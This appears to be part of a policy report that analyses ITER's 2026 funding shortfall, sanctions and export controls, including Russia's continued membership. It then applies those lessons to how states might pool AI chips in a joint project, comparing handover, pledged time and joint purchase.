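According to the letter, Barabaschi told staff on 1 July that the Council had agreed to plan for a shortfall of about 170 million euros a year, or 20 percent of annual income. The ITER Organization would cut its posts by 6 to 8 percent. A separate message to staff announced that the organization would postpone work on about 20 systems to save about 200 million euros by the end of 2028. Most of the postponed work was not urgent for starting research in 2035, and managers hoped to resume it once cash flow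 improved, possibly before 2029.

The Council's press release, published by the ITER Organization five days earlier, praised the project's progress and did not mention the shortfall or the job cuts.

The unions blame reduced cash contributions from "several Members" without naming them, but the United States is clearly one. According to the Department of Energy, Congress provided $56 million in cash for the ITER Organization in fiscal year 2025 and none in 2026, and the department requested none for 2027. The department still plans to pay $703 million in cash after 2027, more than half of the $1.313 billion total for construction.

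A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap is American. If 170 million euros is 20 percent of the ITER Organization's income, it was expecting about 850 million a year. The United States accounted for 16 percent of the contributions called for in 2024. If its share stayed the same and it paid nothing, the loss would be:

850 × 0.16 = 136 million euros a year

That would be four fifths of the shortfall, but the American share changes from year to year as members earn credit, so the true figure could be quite different. If the unions are right that "several" members are behind, at least one other than the United States must be.

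The United States stopped paying cash but kept funding its own hardware, and its whole appropriation for 2026 went to in-kind contributions. Because money for hardware contracts is spent domestically, budget cuts in an in-kind system tend to fall on the central organization, which has to assemble everyone's parts with whatever cash it receives.

The announced savings cover between half and two thirds of the shortfall. The ITER Organization had 1,092 staff at the end of 2025 and spent 191 million euros on them that year, according to its *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026). Cutting 6 to 8 percent of staff, or 66 to 87 people, saves roughly 12 to 15 million euros a year. Postponing work saves another 80 to 100 million euros a year, depending on when the savings begin.

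The rest may have to come from reserves, which were already shrinking. The ITER Organization's cash fell from 809 million euros to 545 million during 2024. Euratom asked in November 2025 for a formal account of unspent money, and the unions want to know whether the Council considered using it before cutting jobs. That is a fair question, but at the 2024 rate the remaining cash would run out in about two years.

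The unions also argue that the ITER Organization can resume postponed work but cannot easily replace the people who knew how to do it. Managers issued the dismissals on 31 July, five weeks after the Council changed the staff rules on 26 June. The letter gives two versions of the change in notice periods, from nine months to three in its text and from six to four in its table. The contracts were to end on 30 November, four months after the dismissals, which fits the table.

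### What has gone well

ITER has performed much better against its latest plan than against earlier ones. The ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reports that the project's schedule and cost indices were both above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025. The schedule index is the value of the work completed divided by the value of the work planned, so a figure above 1.0 means that more work was completed than planned. The cost index is the value of the work completed divided by its actual cost, so a figure above 1.0 means that the work cost less than budgeted.

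These figures measure progress against a schedule the ITER Organization wrote after the delays. They show that the new plan is realistic and that crews are working well, but not that ITER has recovered any lost time.

Members have also kept delivering. All the parts of the American central solenoid are now on site, including a spare module, which is a sensible precaution because the magnet would take years to replace. Fusion for Energy describes the vessel sector that arrived in October as the last of ITER's large components. Many smaller systems are still to come, and US ITER reported in February 2026 that the American share of the work was just over 54 percent complete.

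No ITER member has left, although six of the seven could have. According to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council* (2026), all seven sent senior representatives to the June 2026 Council meeting, including Russia, despite European sanctions. In-kind contributions may help explain why members stay. A member that leaves loses access to a machine its own industry helped build, and still owes the rest of its construction share.

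American support is the least certain. The White House's Office of Management and Budget calls ITER "overbudget" in the president's 2027 budget and wants to move money to domestic fusion projects. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2026 Congressional Justification* requests $77.5 million for ITER while the department reassesses the project's place in American fusion strategy. Congress more than doubled that request. The department requested $77.5 million again for 2027, with the reassessment still under way.

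If Congress grants only the requested amount for 2027, it will still have to provide about $2.44 billion for American hardware in later years. To finish the hardware by December 2035, as US ITER expects, Congress would have to provide roughly $300 million a year from 2028, nearly four times the 2027 request. A member can therefore fall further behind on its contributions while still taking part in the project.

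### Which faults chips would repeat

States pooling AI chips would avoid ITER's worst manufacturing problems. A chipmaker sells the same product to many customers and has tested it thousands of times before a government places an order. If one chip fails, a technician replaces it with a spare, but ITER has no spare vacuum vessel.

Chips fail often. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and attributed about 220 of them to faults in the processors or their memory. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 25 such faults a day. The project would need spares, technicians and software that regularly saves the training run's progress, but it could plan for these because the failures are small and fairly predictable.

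A design fault could affect every chip in a delivery, as the weak supports affected every set of focusing magnets at CERN. In 2024 Nvidia had to correct a flaw in its Blackwell chips, which delayed the first large shipments by some months. The manufacturer has a strong commercial reason to fix such a fault quickly, but a joint project would be one customer among many and might have to wait behind larger buyers for replacements.

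Poor fit could also recur, this time between the chips and the building that houses them. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs about 120 kilowatts and liquid cooling, while many data centers use air cooling and can supply only a fraction of that power to each rack. If one state built the hall and another bought the chips, both could meet their own specifications and the machines still could not run. The project should fix the limits on power, cooling, weight and network connections before anyone orders equipment, and make one engineer responsible for approving changes.

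Contributions would be at least as likely to arrive late as they are at ITER. A state can buy standard chips faster than it can make a sector of ITER's vacuum vessel, but it still depends on parliaments, export licenses, grid connections and the manufacturer's queue. ITER cannot run with only part of a reactor, whereas a compute project could start with the chips it had. A training run planned for the full cluster would still take longer or have to wait.

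Missing cash would hurt an AI project sooner than it has hurt ITER. Suppose a data center has a cash budget of 100 million euros a year and spends 63 million of it on electricity. If a fifth of the cash does not arrive and the project protects its staff and maintenance, it has to save 20 million on electricity by switching off almost a third of its chips. ITER can postpone a heating system for two years and install it later, but an AI project cannot recover the computing time it loses.

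Each member should therefore deposit at least a year's running costs when it delivers its chips, and the project should be able to reduce a member's computing time if its deposit runs low. Otherwise, governments will have the same incentive as at ITER to keep buying equipment from favored suppliers and leave someone else to pay for the electricity.

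## Export controls and sanctions

Export controls and sanctions can stop a member from sending a contribution it has already finished and paid for. Governments require licenses to export certain sensitive goods, and in a conflict they may ban most trade with a rival. ITER's members include China, Russia and the United States, and some of its technology has military uses. Tritium, for example, is half of ITER's planned fuel and is also used in many nuclear weapons.

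### Peaceful use and export licenses at ITER

Article 20 of the treaty, as published by the European Commission, requires the ITER Organization and its members to use anything they receive or develop under the treaty solely for peaceful purposes. They may not pass it to anyone who would use it to make nuclear weapons or for any other non-peaceful purpose. For example, a Russian institute that improves a microwave source while building it for ITER may not sell that improvement to the army. The article does not restrict what members develop independently, such as an improvement from a separate national program.

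The article does not provide for inspectors. Members agree to consult one another about problems. The Council sets a policy on peaceful use by unanimous vote, so any member can block a stricter policy. A working group on export control advises the Council. In the 2012 arrangement that Minihane drafted, the American agency agrees to apply any of the group's provisions that the Council approves.

The same arrangement makes the agency responsible for exporting an item. If a laser from the United States needs an export license, the agency applies to the US government for one, and the laser can't leave the country if the government refuses. The agency also handles customs in every country the shipment passes through and supplies documents showing that the export is for the ITER Organization's official activities.

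The United States would not have broken the treaty, because under Article 20(5) no member has to transfer material, equipment or technology contrary to its national export laws. Each member writes its own export laws, so even after promising equipment, it can change those laws and lawfully refuse to deliver.

The exception does not mention money, so a member that could not ship an item would apparently still owe its share of construction. Under the American arrangement, the agency would have to pay for a replacement. The member might argue that the treaty also excuses it from paying, and it could refuse arbitration.

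### Why Russia is still in ITER

*Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026) recounts how the EU shut Russia out of the Horizon Europe and Euratom research programs after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The EU did not shut Russia out of ITER, and within three weeks of the invasion Science|Business (2022) reported that the other members could not exclude it. The ITER treaty lets a member withdraw but has no procedure for expelling one. Adding such a procedure would require every member, including Russia, to ratify an amendment.

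EU sanctions leave room for ITER. The main regulation bans exports to Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and of many other advanced technologies. The June 2023 version (European Union, 2023) still lets national authorities license exports for "civil nuclear cooperation, in particular in the field of research and development", if the goods are for a non-military user and a non-military use. Another article bars Russian state bodies from receiving public money under EU and Euratom programs, but exempts cooperation under the ITER Agreement by name.

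The EU has tightened its rules on research since then. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506*, adopted in April 2026, extends a ban on accepting Russian funding so that it covers universities, research institutes and public agencies that carry out research. According to the preamble, such funding can give Russia knowledge and access to infrastructure. Russia gets both through ITER, where its work has continued.

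#### What Russia has delivered

In November 2022, Russia shipped a ring-shaped magnet nine meters wide, one of six that will help control the shape and position of the plasma, according to Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022). It reached France in early 2023. Russia is also responsible for switchgear, the heavy conductors that carry current to the magnets, and resistors that absorb the magnets' energy in an emergency, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

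By the end of 2024 Russia had earned 133 kIUA of credit, or 41 percent of what it owes for construction. Some of the rest is cash, but Russia still has a good deal of equipment to deliver. In December 2026 Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said that work would stop if the expected Russian parts did not arrive. They include gyrotrons (microwave sources), measuring instruments, and parts of the reactor's inner wall and of the divertor, which takes the most intense heat from the plasma. Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026), citing the Russian state news agency TASS, also quotes him as saying that nobody else supplies what Russia does.

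Bécoulet was speaking at a conference in St. Petersburg that the Russian government helped organize. The second claim needs some qualification because, although nobody else has been assigned Russia's packages, Japan, Europe and India are also making gyrotrons for ITER. Other members could probably learn to make most of the missing parts, but it might take them years and someone would have to fund the work.

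#### The dispute in Brussels

In May 2025 three members of the European Parliament from the center-right European People's Party asked the European Commission how it planned to end Russia's participation in ITER. According to Leave Russia, a website that tracks organizations' ties with the country, the three noted that the EU's plan to stop depending on Russian energy did not mention fusion. In *Russia’s involvement in ITER*, Teodorescu Måwe (2025) called Russia's membership deeply problematic but conceded that excluding one party would endanger the whole project. Energy Commissioner Dan Jørgensen replied that an ITER member can leave only by its own choice.

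The ITER Organization has meanwhile expanded its ties with Russia. On 4 June 2026, Director-General Pietro Barabaschi signed an agreement in St. Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research center, on joint research and the training of young scientists (ITER, 2026). Russia's science minister visited the ITER site in France with a large delegation in July. By September, Euronews had published a long report, *The Russian exception* (2026), on the contrast between this cooperation and the EU's other policies.

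Critics object to Rosatom's military role as well as the symbolism. Russia's Domestic Agency belongs to Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. RUSI, a British defense think tank, describes Rosatom in *Rosatom is a Military Supplier* as an important source of conventional military technology for the war. Lapenko (2026) argues in *The unpeaceful atom* that Europe still treats large-scale science as if it were separate from politics. In November 2026, Ukraine's sanctions envoy urged the EU to target Rosatom, according to Euronews (*Ukraine's sanctions envoy urges EU to target Rosatom and alumina sales*, 2026).

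The EU has never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector (Mukhina, 2026), probably more out of concern for power stations than for fusion. EU countries bought about 348 million euros' worth of Russian nuclear fuel in 2025, according to Eurostat figures cited by Harici, and Rosatom has about 44 percent of the world's uranium enrichment capacity. ITER benefits from this caution. If the EU sanctioned Rosatom as a whole, it would have to exempt ITER or find other suppliers for the missing parts.

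Russia has also kept its Council vetoes, including over the choice of Director-General and the admission of new members. When the United Kingdom looked for a way back into the project in 2023, any formal relationship needed Russia's approval, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023).

### How CERN ended its cooperation with Russia

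Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and its institutes took part in experiments under a renewable five-year cooperation agreement. In March 2022 CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. It later decided not to renew the agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024.

The Council had given the experiments more than two years to prepare. Russian institutes had built parts of several detectors. Those parts stayed in place, as CERN's General Conditions require, and other institutes took over their maintenance.

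Russia's share of the experiments' running costs was about 4.5 percent, according to press reports in 2024, and the other participants absorbed it. CERN also had to replace planned Russian contributions to the collider's upgrade, worth about 40 million Swiss francs. CERN could afford the replacement, which came to a little over 3 percent of one year's budget.

Several hundred researchers lost access to CERN because they worked for Russian institutes. The rule depended on employer, not nationality, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could stay, and some researchers changed employers to keep access. CERN also kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international body near Moscow whose largest funder is Russia, and critics in Ukraine saw this as a loophole.

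| | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's position before the invasion | Founding member | Observer with a cooperation agreement |
| How the others could end it | Only with Russia's consent | By letting the agreement expire |
| Russia's vote | Veto over the most important decisions | None |
| Replacing Russia's work | Possibly years for some parts | Mainly money and other institutes' time |

The large legal difference between ITER and CERN may not fully explain why they treated Russia differently. Even with an expulsion clause, ITER's members would have hesitated to expel Russia while they were waiting for Russian switchgear. CERN could be strict because its collider was already running and no single Russian part was delaying its work.

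Under CERN's founding convention, a two-thirds majority of all member states on the Council can also remove a full member that fails to meet its essential obligations. An AI project could adopt a similar rule more safely than ITER could. If it expelled a member that had supplied a tenth of its chips, and the agreement let it keep them, the project would lose only that member's future contributions, which most other members could replace with money. Expelling a member whose companies design or make the chips would be riskier, because it could cut off the supply to everyone.

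### American rules on AI chips

The United States is the member whose export controls matter most for almost any project that wants leading chips. Nvidia and most of its main competitors are American. Their chips are mostly made in Taiwan, but US law also applies to many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the export licenses.

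The bureau decides which chips need a license mainly by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For Nvidia's A100 and H100 at 16 bits:

A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

The main threshold is 4,800, so the rules cover both chips. Slower chips can also need a license if their performance is high relative to their area.

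Under the rules in force in January 2026, an exporter needed a license to send such chips to more than 40 countries, including China, Russia and most of the Gulf states. It also needed a license to supply an organization headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips would go. Shipments to Japan, South Korea, India and most of Europe generally needed no license.

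These rules change often. In January 2025 the department announced that it would require licenses for exports to nearly the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and caps on many other countries. It abandoned the plan in May, days before most of it was to take effect. The department had been expected to refuse applications to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, but in January 2026 it began to consider them. The rules could change several more times during the life of a cluster that runs for five years, so the members would need to check them before each shipment.

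#### How the rules would apply to a joint project

Chips given to an international body would remain subject to US export controls. These controls apply to a chip wherever it is, so moving it from one foreign country to another counts as a re-export, and handing it to a new user in the same country can count as a transfer. Either may need a license, even if the chip is immune from seizure.

Suppose China, France, Japan and South Korea set up a project with its headquarters and main cluster in France. Under the rules of January 2026, the answers would probably have been:

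| Action | American license needed? |
|---|---|
| The project buys H100s for its French site | Generally no |
| A Chinese state agency buys H100s for the same site | Yes, because of the buyer's headquarters |
| The project moves some of the H100s to the United Arab Emirates | Yes |
| A researcher in Beijing uses the French cluster remotely | Generally no, with exceptions for weapons and military intelligence |

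Combining the first and last rows would let Chinese researchers use chips that their own government could not have bought for the project without a license. American officials would notice, and they can require a license for a particular customer by writing to the supplier, without first publishing a rule. In August 2022 they told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to send A100s and H100s to China and Russia, several weeks before they issued the general controls.

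Remote use is the least settled part of the law. The bureau has long held that renting out computing time is not in itself an export of the computer. In May 2025 it warned providers that they may need a license if they know a customer based in China or another embargoed country will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access as it controls shipments. Separate sanctions laws can forbid American companies from serving particular people or countries.

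China could offer its own chips instead, but that might cause trouble for the other members. In the same month as its warning on remote use, the bureau cautioned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology without a license. Nvidia or a member's own companies might refuse to work on a cluster that mixed Ascend chips with Nvidia's.

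### What permission a joint project would need

A project with members and sites only in countries that need no license could start buying immediately, though it would have no protection if the rules changed. A project with a site in a restricted country could apply for a license for each shipment. It could also ask the bureau to approve the data center as a "validated end user". This status allows repeated deliveries without separate licenses in return for security measures, reports and inspections. The bureau can withdraw either a license or this status.

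An exemption written for the project would be better. American export rules already exempt some international work, including nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the International Space Station. The Commerce Department could add a joint AI project by regulation, but a later administration could remove it the same way. An exemption passed by Congress would take longer to obtain but would be harder to undo.

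The exemption should cover everything the project will need during the cluster's life:

- the first delivery, and later moves between the project's sites
- replacement chips, spare parts and network equipment
- software, updates and technical help
- remote use by researchers from every member state
- copies of the model weights for the members

The last item matters because the abandoned 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, as well as chips. Without that item, a member could pay for a model and then be unable to take a copy home.

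The US government would probably refuse such broad terms for a project that included China, and might demand a say in who the users are even in a project of allies. The members should find out which terms it would accept before they build anything. The EU's exemption for ITER was easier to write because fusion has no near-term military use comparable to AI's and Europe was protecting a project on its own territory.

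States are unlikely to give up the right that Article 20(5) of ITER's treaty preserves, but they can put a price on it. Suppose a member promises 10,000 chips and then blocks their export. If the project has to rent replacements at 2 dollars per chip per hour, the cost for a year is:

10,000 × 24 × 365 × 2 = 175.2 million dollars

The agreement could require the member to pay that amount for each year of delay, possibly from a deposit. The member would keep control of its exports, and the other members would not bear the cost of its decision.

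### Spare parts and software after delivery

The ITER Organization has an irrevocable license to the know-how needed for repairs. A joint AI project is unlikely to get such a license. It would own its chips but still depend on their maker for replacements, security fixes and much of the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

Losing the supply of replacements would weaken a cluster gradually. Suppose a project has 100,000 chips and 5,000 spares, and 5 percent of the working chips fail for good each year. If the supplier stops deliveries, the spares cover the first year's failures. The project still has 95,000 working chips after two years and about 90,000 after three. It would lose more by being unable to buy the next generation of chips while its competitors can. If the cost of computing halves every two years, competitors could buy nearly three times as much for the same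 money after three years.

Software can fail sooner. Some programs regularly check with the supplier that the user's license is still valid, and they could stop working within days if the supplier ended it. Others would keep working without updates, but newly discovered security flaws would go unpatched, which is a serious risk for a project whose model weights are worth stealing.

The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in February 2025, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Later that year the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German alternative. An office can change email providers in a few months, but moving a large AI training program to another company's chips requires rewriting and testing a lot of specialized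 code.

The project can reduce its dependence on suppliers by holding at least a year's spares, buying permanent software licenses that need no contact with the supplier, and keeping copies of every software version it uses. It should also have the right to hire other companies for repairs. Buying chips from two suppliers would help in commercial disputes, but not in an American embargo if both were American.

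A purchase contract cannot require a company to break its own country's export law. If the US government ordered Nvidia to stop supporting the cluster, Nvidia would have to obey, and the contract would probably excuse it for stopping. Members that wanted protection against such an order would need a commitment from the US government, ideally with a notice period long enough to stock up on parts.

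## Three ways for states to contribute AI compute

A state that has chips and may export them can give them to a joint body, keep them and pledge time on them, or pay toward a machine that the joint body buys. People who design joint AI projects have written a lot about goals and voting but very little about choosing among these options.

### Proposals for a joint project

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Europe could build a competitive project for about 31.5 billion euros over three years. The project would run 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, on no more than five campuses. The superchips would cost 13 billion, buildings and cooling 6.5 billion, the connections between chips 5 billion, staff 4.5 billion, energy 1.5 billion and other operations 1 billion. The energy figure looks too high, because the paper's assumed electricity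 price and workload imply a little under 0.9 billion, but correcting it would barely change the total.

*Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up from the International Center for Future Generations, proposes making the project an EU joint undertaking like EuroHPC. It would rely mainly on money from the EU, national governments and companies. The only way for states to contribute in kind under the funding plan would be to host a computing site and finance their own infrastructure.

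Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a single center founded by treaty, with only public funding and a budget secured for decades. They complain that the European Commission calls its AI gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI" when the two have little in common. The think tank rejects a treaty as too slow, noting that EuroHPC was operating ten months after it was proposed. Hoos and Irgens think a treaty would protect the center from the Commission and from short political cycles. Because the hardware lasts about five years, speed probably matters more than that protection at the start. Either version would be funded mostly in cash, as CERN is.

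Other proposals include companies or countries outside Europe. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, imagines a coalition of companies and countries that first builds highly secure data centers, then works on safety, and only then pools its computing to train much more capable models. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give members equity in return for investment and ban the largest training runs everywhere else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and half the project's data centers. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, whose members shared communications satellites while each country kept its own ground stations. Forethought examines this model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

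Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that reaching the frontier would cost roughly 500 billion dollars over four years for about 3 million chips, more than seven times as many as Juijn and colleagues wanted. Leicht calls the figures guesses and doubts that any group of governments would pay. Even so, the gap between the two estimates, made about two years apart, is a good reason not to fix a hardware budget for decades.

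Few of these plans mention contributions of equipment. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, suggesting that members could contribute money, computing infrastructure, data or skilled people and receive matching access and licensing rights. It does not discuss when chips would change owner, who would test them or how much credit members would get for them, which are the main subjects of an ITER Procurement Arrangement.

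### An invented consortium

Suppose three states want to run 100,000 chips for five years. State A can supply the chips, which cost 3 billion euros. State B has a site with 140 megawatts of spare power, about what 100,000 Nvidia H100s need, and will spend 1.5 billion euros on a data center there. State C has no chips or spare power but will pay 1.5 billion euros in cash.

### Handing the chips over

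Under an arrangement like ITER's, A delivers its chips to B's data center, and the joint body owns the chips once they pass a test at full load. B gives or leases the building to the joint body. C's money goes into the common budget. The main attraction is that each state can contribute what it has.

C's money has to cover the running costs. If electricity costs 60 euros per megawatt-hour, the yearly bill is:

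140 × 24 × 365 × 60 = 73.6 million euros

That takes 368 million of C's 1.5 billion over five years and leaves about 226 million a year for staff, spare parts and the network.

The joint body's own employees run the machines. B has no legal right to turn them off, but it can cut the power or lock the gate. C can cause trouble more slowly by not paying. A has the least control, because it has given away 3 billion euros' worth of equipment that now sits in another country. A keeps some influence only if its companies supply the spare parts and software.

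All 100,000 chips are in one place, so the joint body can use them to train one large model. The joint body would normally own that model and license it to the members. But the weights would be in B's building, so A and C would need copies elsewhere to be sure of keeping the model.

If A leaves after two years, the joint body keeps every chip. If B stops cooperating, the joint body still owns every chip but cannot use any of them. If C leaves, the cluster stays intact but the electricity bill goes unpaid.

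Replacing the chips is the weakest part of this arrangement. After five years, B's building is still useful, C can pay again, and A may feel that it has already done its share. The members should therefore agree who will supply the second set of chips before A delivers the first.

### Pledging time

The computing grid for the Large Hadron Collider works because nearly every partner has a computing center. In the invented consortium, only A has machines. B has an empty building and C has money, so neither can pledge computing time until it has chips.

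B and C could solve this together. Suppose C spends 1.2 billion euros on 40,000 chips and puts them in B's building, while A keeps its chips at home and pledges time on 60,000 of them. The project again has 100,000 chips, but the members now pay for two data centers and two sets of staff, and A has to find its own power. Each owner pays for its own electricity and replacements, so the joint body needs only a small office and very little cash.

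A has much more control than it would after a handover, because it can stop 60 percent of the computing in minutes without breaking in or seizing property. C is less secure than its ownership suggests, because its chips depend on B's power supply.

A's 60,000 chips would allow the largest training run at a single site, so the members would probably train their joint model there. A's staff would then have the finished weights before anyone else. The agreement could declare the model common property, but B and C would still depend on A to send them copies. The safest rule would be to send every member a copy at regular points during training, so that a dispute near the end could not leave B and C with nothing.

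If the members follow that rule, pledging protects the model better than it protects computing capacity. After A leaves, B and C still have a recent copy of the model and 40,000 chips to run or improve it, whereas if B cuts off a jointly owned cluster, the other members may have copies but no chips. But with copies spread among the members, the model is only as secure as the least careful member's copy.

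### Buying a machine together

In a joint purchase, the members pay the joint body, which orders the chips. B hosts them under a contract and gets credit for the building. A has to contribute its 3 billion euros in cash, unless it can offer something better, such as a place near the front of a manufacturer's queue.

The joint body gets title and warranty directly from the seller. It can choose one model of chip for the whole cluster and claim against one company if the chips are faulty. The joint body is also safer before delivery. If A promised chips and its government then blocked the shipment, the joint body would have only a claim against A, whereas it could look for another seller if it were buying with money already in its account.

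EuroHPC leaves the daily running of its machines to the host's computing center. If the consortium copied this, B would control the operators as well as the power supply. The joint body could instead employ the operators itself, as in the handover. This would cost more but give B fewer ways to interfere unnoticed.

EuroHPC also divides computing time by payment, but that alone does not produce a joint model. A might use its half of the time to train one model while B and C trained two smaller ones. To train a model together, the members have to contribute their time simultaneously. A 90-day run on the whole cluster takes about a quarter of the year, so each member would contribute about a quarter of its yearly allowance during those three months. The agreement should reserve that period in advance and specify who will own the model, because owning the computer does not give the joint body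 ownership of the models users train on it.

The members pay for each new generation of chips together, and one that leaves between generations has nothing to reclaim.

| | Handover | Pledge | Joint purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Joint body, after a test | A and C | Joint body, from the seller |
| Control of the buildings | B | A at home, B for C's chips | B, under a hosting contract |
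| Who can switch chips off | Joint body's staff, or B | A for its own, B or C for the rest | The operator, or B |
| Who pays for power | Joint body, with C's cash | Owner of each machine | All members, by share |
| Who replaces the chips | Nobody, unless agreed in advance | Each owner, when it chooses | Joint body, with new money |
| One large model | Yes, on 100,000 chips | Yes, on 60,000 chips, or more with very fast links | Yes, if members combine their time |
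| Who holds the model | Joint body, with the weights in B | A first, then anyone with a copy | Depends on the agreement, with the weights in B |
| Left if A stops cooperating | All 100,000 chips | 40,000 chips | All 100,000 chips |
| Left if B stops cooperating | No usable chips | A's 60,000 chips | No usable chips |
| Left if C stops cooperating | All the chips, but no cash for power | A's 60,000 chips | All the chips, with a gap in the running budget |

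The last row assumes that C has already paid for its share of any joint purchase.

### Who can switch the machines off

B, as host, has an advantage in both arrangements that put all the chips there. Forethought proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. Since B can already shut down the chips by cutting their electricity, the switches would mainly give A and C that ability too.

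The details matter a great deal. If one member can use the switch alone, any of the three can stop the project during a dispute about something else. An idle day for 100,000 chips, at a rental price of 2 dollars per chip per hour, wastes 4.8 million dollars:

100,000 × 24 × 2 = 4.8 million dollars

If two of the three members have to agree to stop the machines, a single member cannot disrupt the work so easily, but it also cannot stop a training run that it alone considers dangerous. A sensible compromise would let any member pause the machines for a day or two and require a second member's consent to extend the pause.

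Forethought also proposes encrypting the model's weights and distributing parts of them among the founders. If the three states split the key so that any two could rebuild it, no state could use a stored copy alone, and one state's departure would not lock out the other two. But any two could exclude the third. Requiring all three parts would prevent that but would let any one state permanently block the others.

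Encryption protects a stored model better than one that is running. Chips normally need the weights in readable form to run the model, and B's technicians have access to the chips. Some chips can process data inside a protected area and keep it encrypted everywhere else. When Brundage was writing, companies generally considered this impractical for the most advanced models, because a full-size model did not fit into the protected area.

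A might also try to keep control of chips that it has given away. Brundage wants governments and companies to develop security features for chips, including location trackers and tamper-proof identifiers, which could help the members check that nobody has moved or altered the hardware. But if A could use such a feature to disable the chips remotely, the joint body would own machines that worked only with A's permission. The acceptance test should therefore include transferring every digital key to the joint body and checking that A's old keys no longer work.

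Brundage mentions another arrangement, in which companies share a government's power supply and guards but each has its own chips inside the data center. States could do the same, which would save money on buildings and security and let competitors take part without pooling everything. However, the host could cut the power, and any owner could remove its chips.

### The case for cash

Unlike ITER's magnets, AI chips are standard goods. If a state bought 10,000 chips from Nvidia and gave them to the joint body, it would only add a step. If states gave money instead, the joint body could place one large order, probably at a better price, and the states wouldn't have to agree on what a two-year-old chip is worth.

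This objection is right for most states most of the time, but it is weaker when a member has something the joint body can't buy.

The clearest example is scarce supply. Leicht expects a new project to have trouble getting enough chips from Nvidia, and reports that Anthropic pays 1.25 billion dollars a month to rent a single cluster from xAI. If the joint body would have to wait a year for chips and A has them now, A's contribution is worth more than its price in cash. How much more depends on how soon the joint body needs the chips. If the cost of equivalent computing halves every two years, the same money buys about 41 percent more after a year's wait. A project doing long-term safety research might prefer to wait, while one trying to keep up with leading companies probably could not. Even then, A might not need to give any chips, because it could transfer its place in the queue and let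 the joint body pay.

Export permission can also be worth more than money, but only a state with the power to grant it can contribute it. The United States could supply American chips and promise to let the project keep using and repairing them. If Germany bought the same chips and donated them to the project, the project would not get that promise and might need permission for the extra transfer.

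Governments can also withdraw permission quickly. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, the US ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The order covered models rather than chips, but it shows how little notice a foreign partner might get.

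Leicht suggests that a coalition without the United States could protect its chip purchases by threatening to withhold equipment and materials that American chip companies need, but calls this highly risky. It could work only if the coalition's members controlled such supplies.

States that want to spend their money at home have a much better reason to contribute buildings than chips. In the budget by Juijn and colleagues, chips and their connections account for 57 percent of the cost, and most of that money would leave Europe however the members paid. Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure account for 21 percent, much of which would go to local builders and electricians. B therefore has good reason to contribute its data center in kind, but A has the same reason to contribute chips only if its own companies make them, or at least build the servers.

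Local spending can also protect a contribution from budget cuts, as it seems to have done for ITER's American hardware in 2026. Chips bought abroad would not have that protection, because canceling the order would upset few domestic suppliers, so giving them in kind would be no safer than giving cash. Leicht's remedy is for governments to commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form that a departing member cannot take back.

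States could also contribute buildings and machines that already exist. A state with a powered but half-empty data center can offer it much sooner than the joint body could build one. Existing chips would be less useful. Abecassis and colleagues, using Epoch AI's database of known clusters, put the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025, against 1,079,000 for the United States. The 200,000 superchips in the European plan would equal roughly a million H100s, so all the listed machines in those six countries would supply about 8 percent of that. The machines are also spread across many buildings, and moving them would take time and break some, so their owners would usually do better to pledge computing time on them than to hand them over.

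The best mix for the hypothetical consortium is probably a building from B and cash from A and C, unless A can deliver chips much sooner than the joint body could buy them. If A still insists on giving chips for political reasons, the other members should ask for the chip model they would have bought themselves and enough cash to run it.

### The case for pledges

A more radical objection is that states do not need to give or buy anything together, because they could keep their machines and train a shared model over the internet. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations, is testing this idea in *Project Tapestry*. Partners would keep their data and computers, exchange only model weights, and receive the right to build their own versions of the shared model.

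In September 2026 it published findings from two trials across sites in India, Australia and the United States. When a site lost its connection, the others kept training with the last update they had received. This finding supports the idea because a project built this way could survive a member's sudden departure, though with less computing power.

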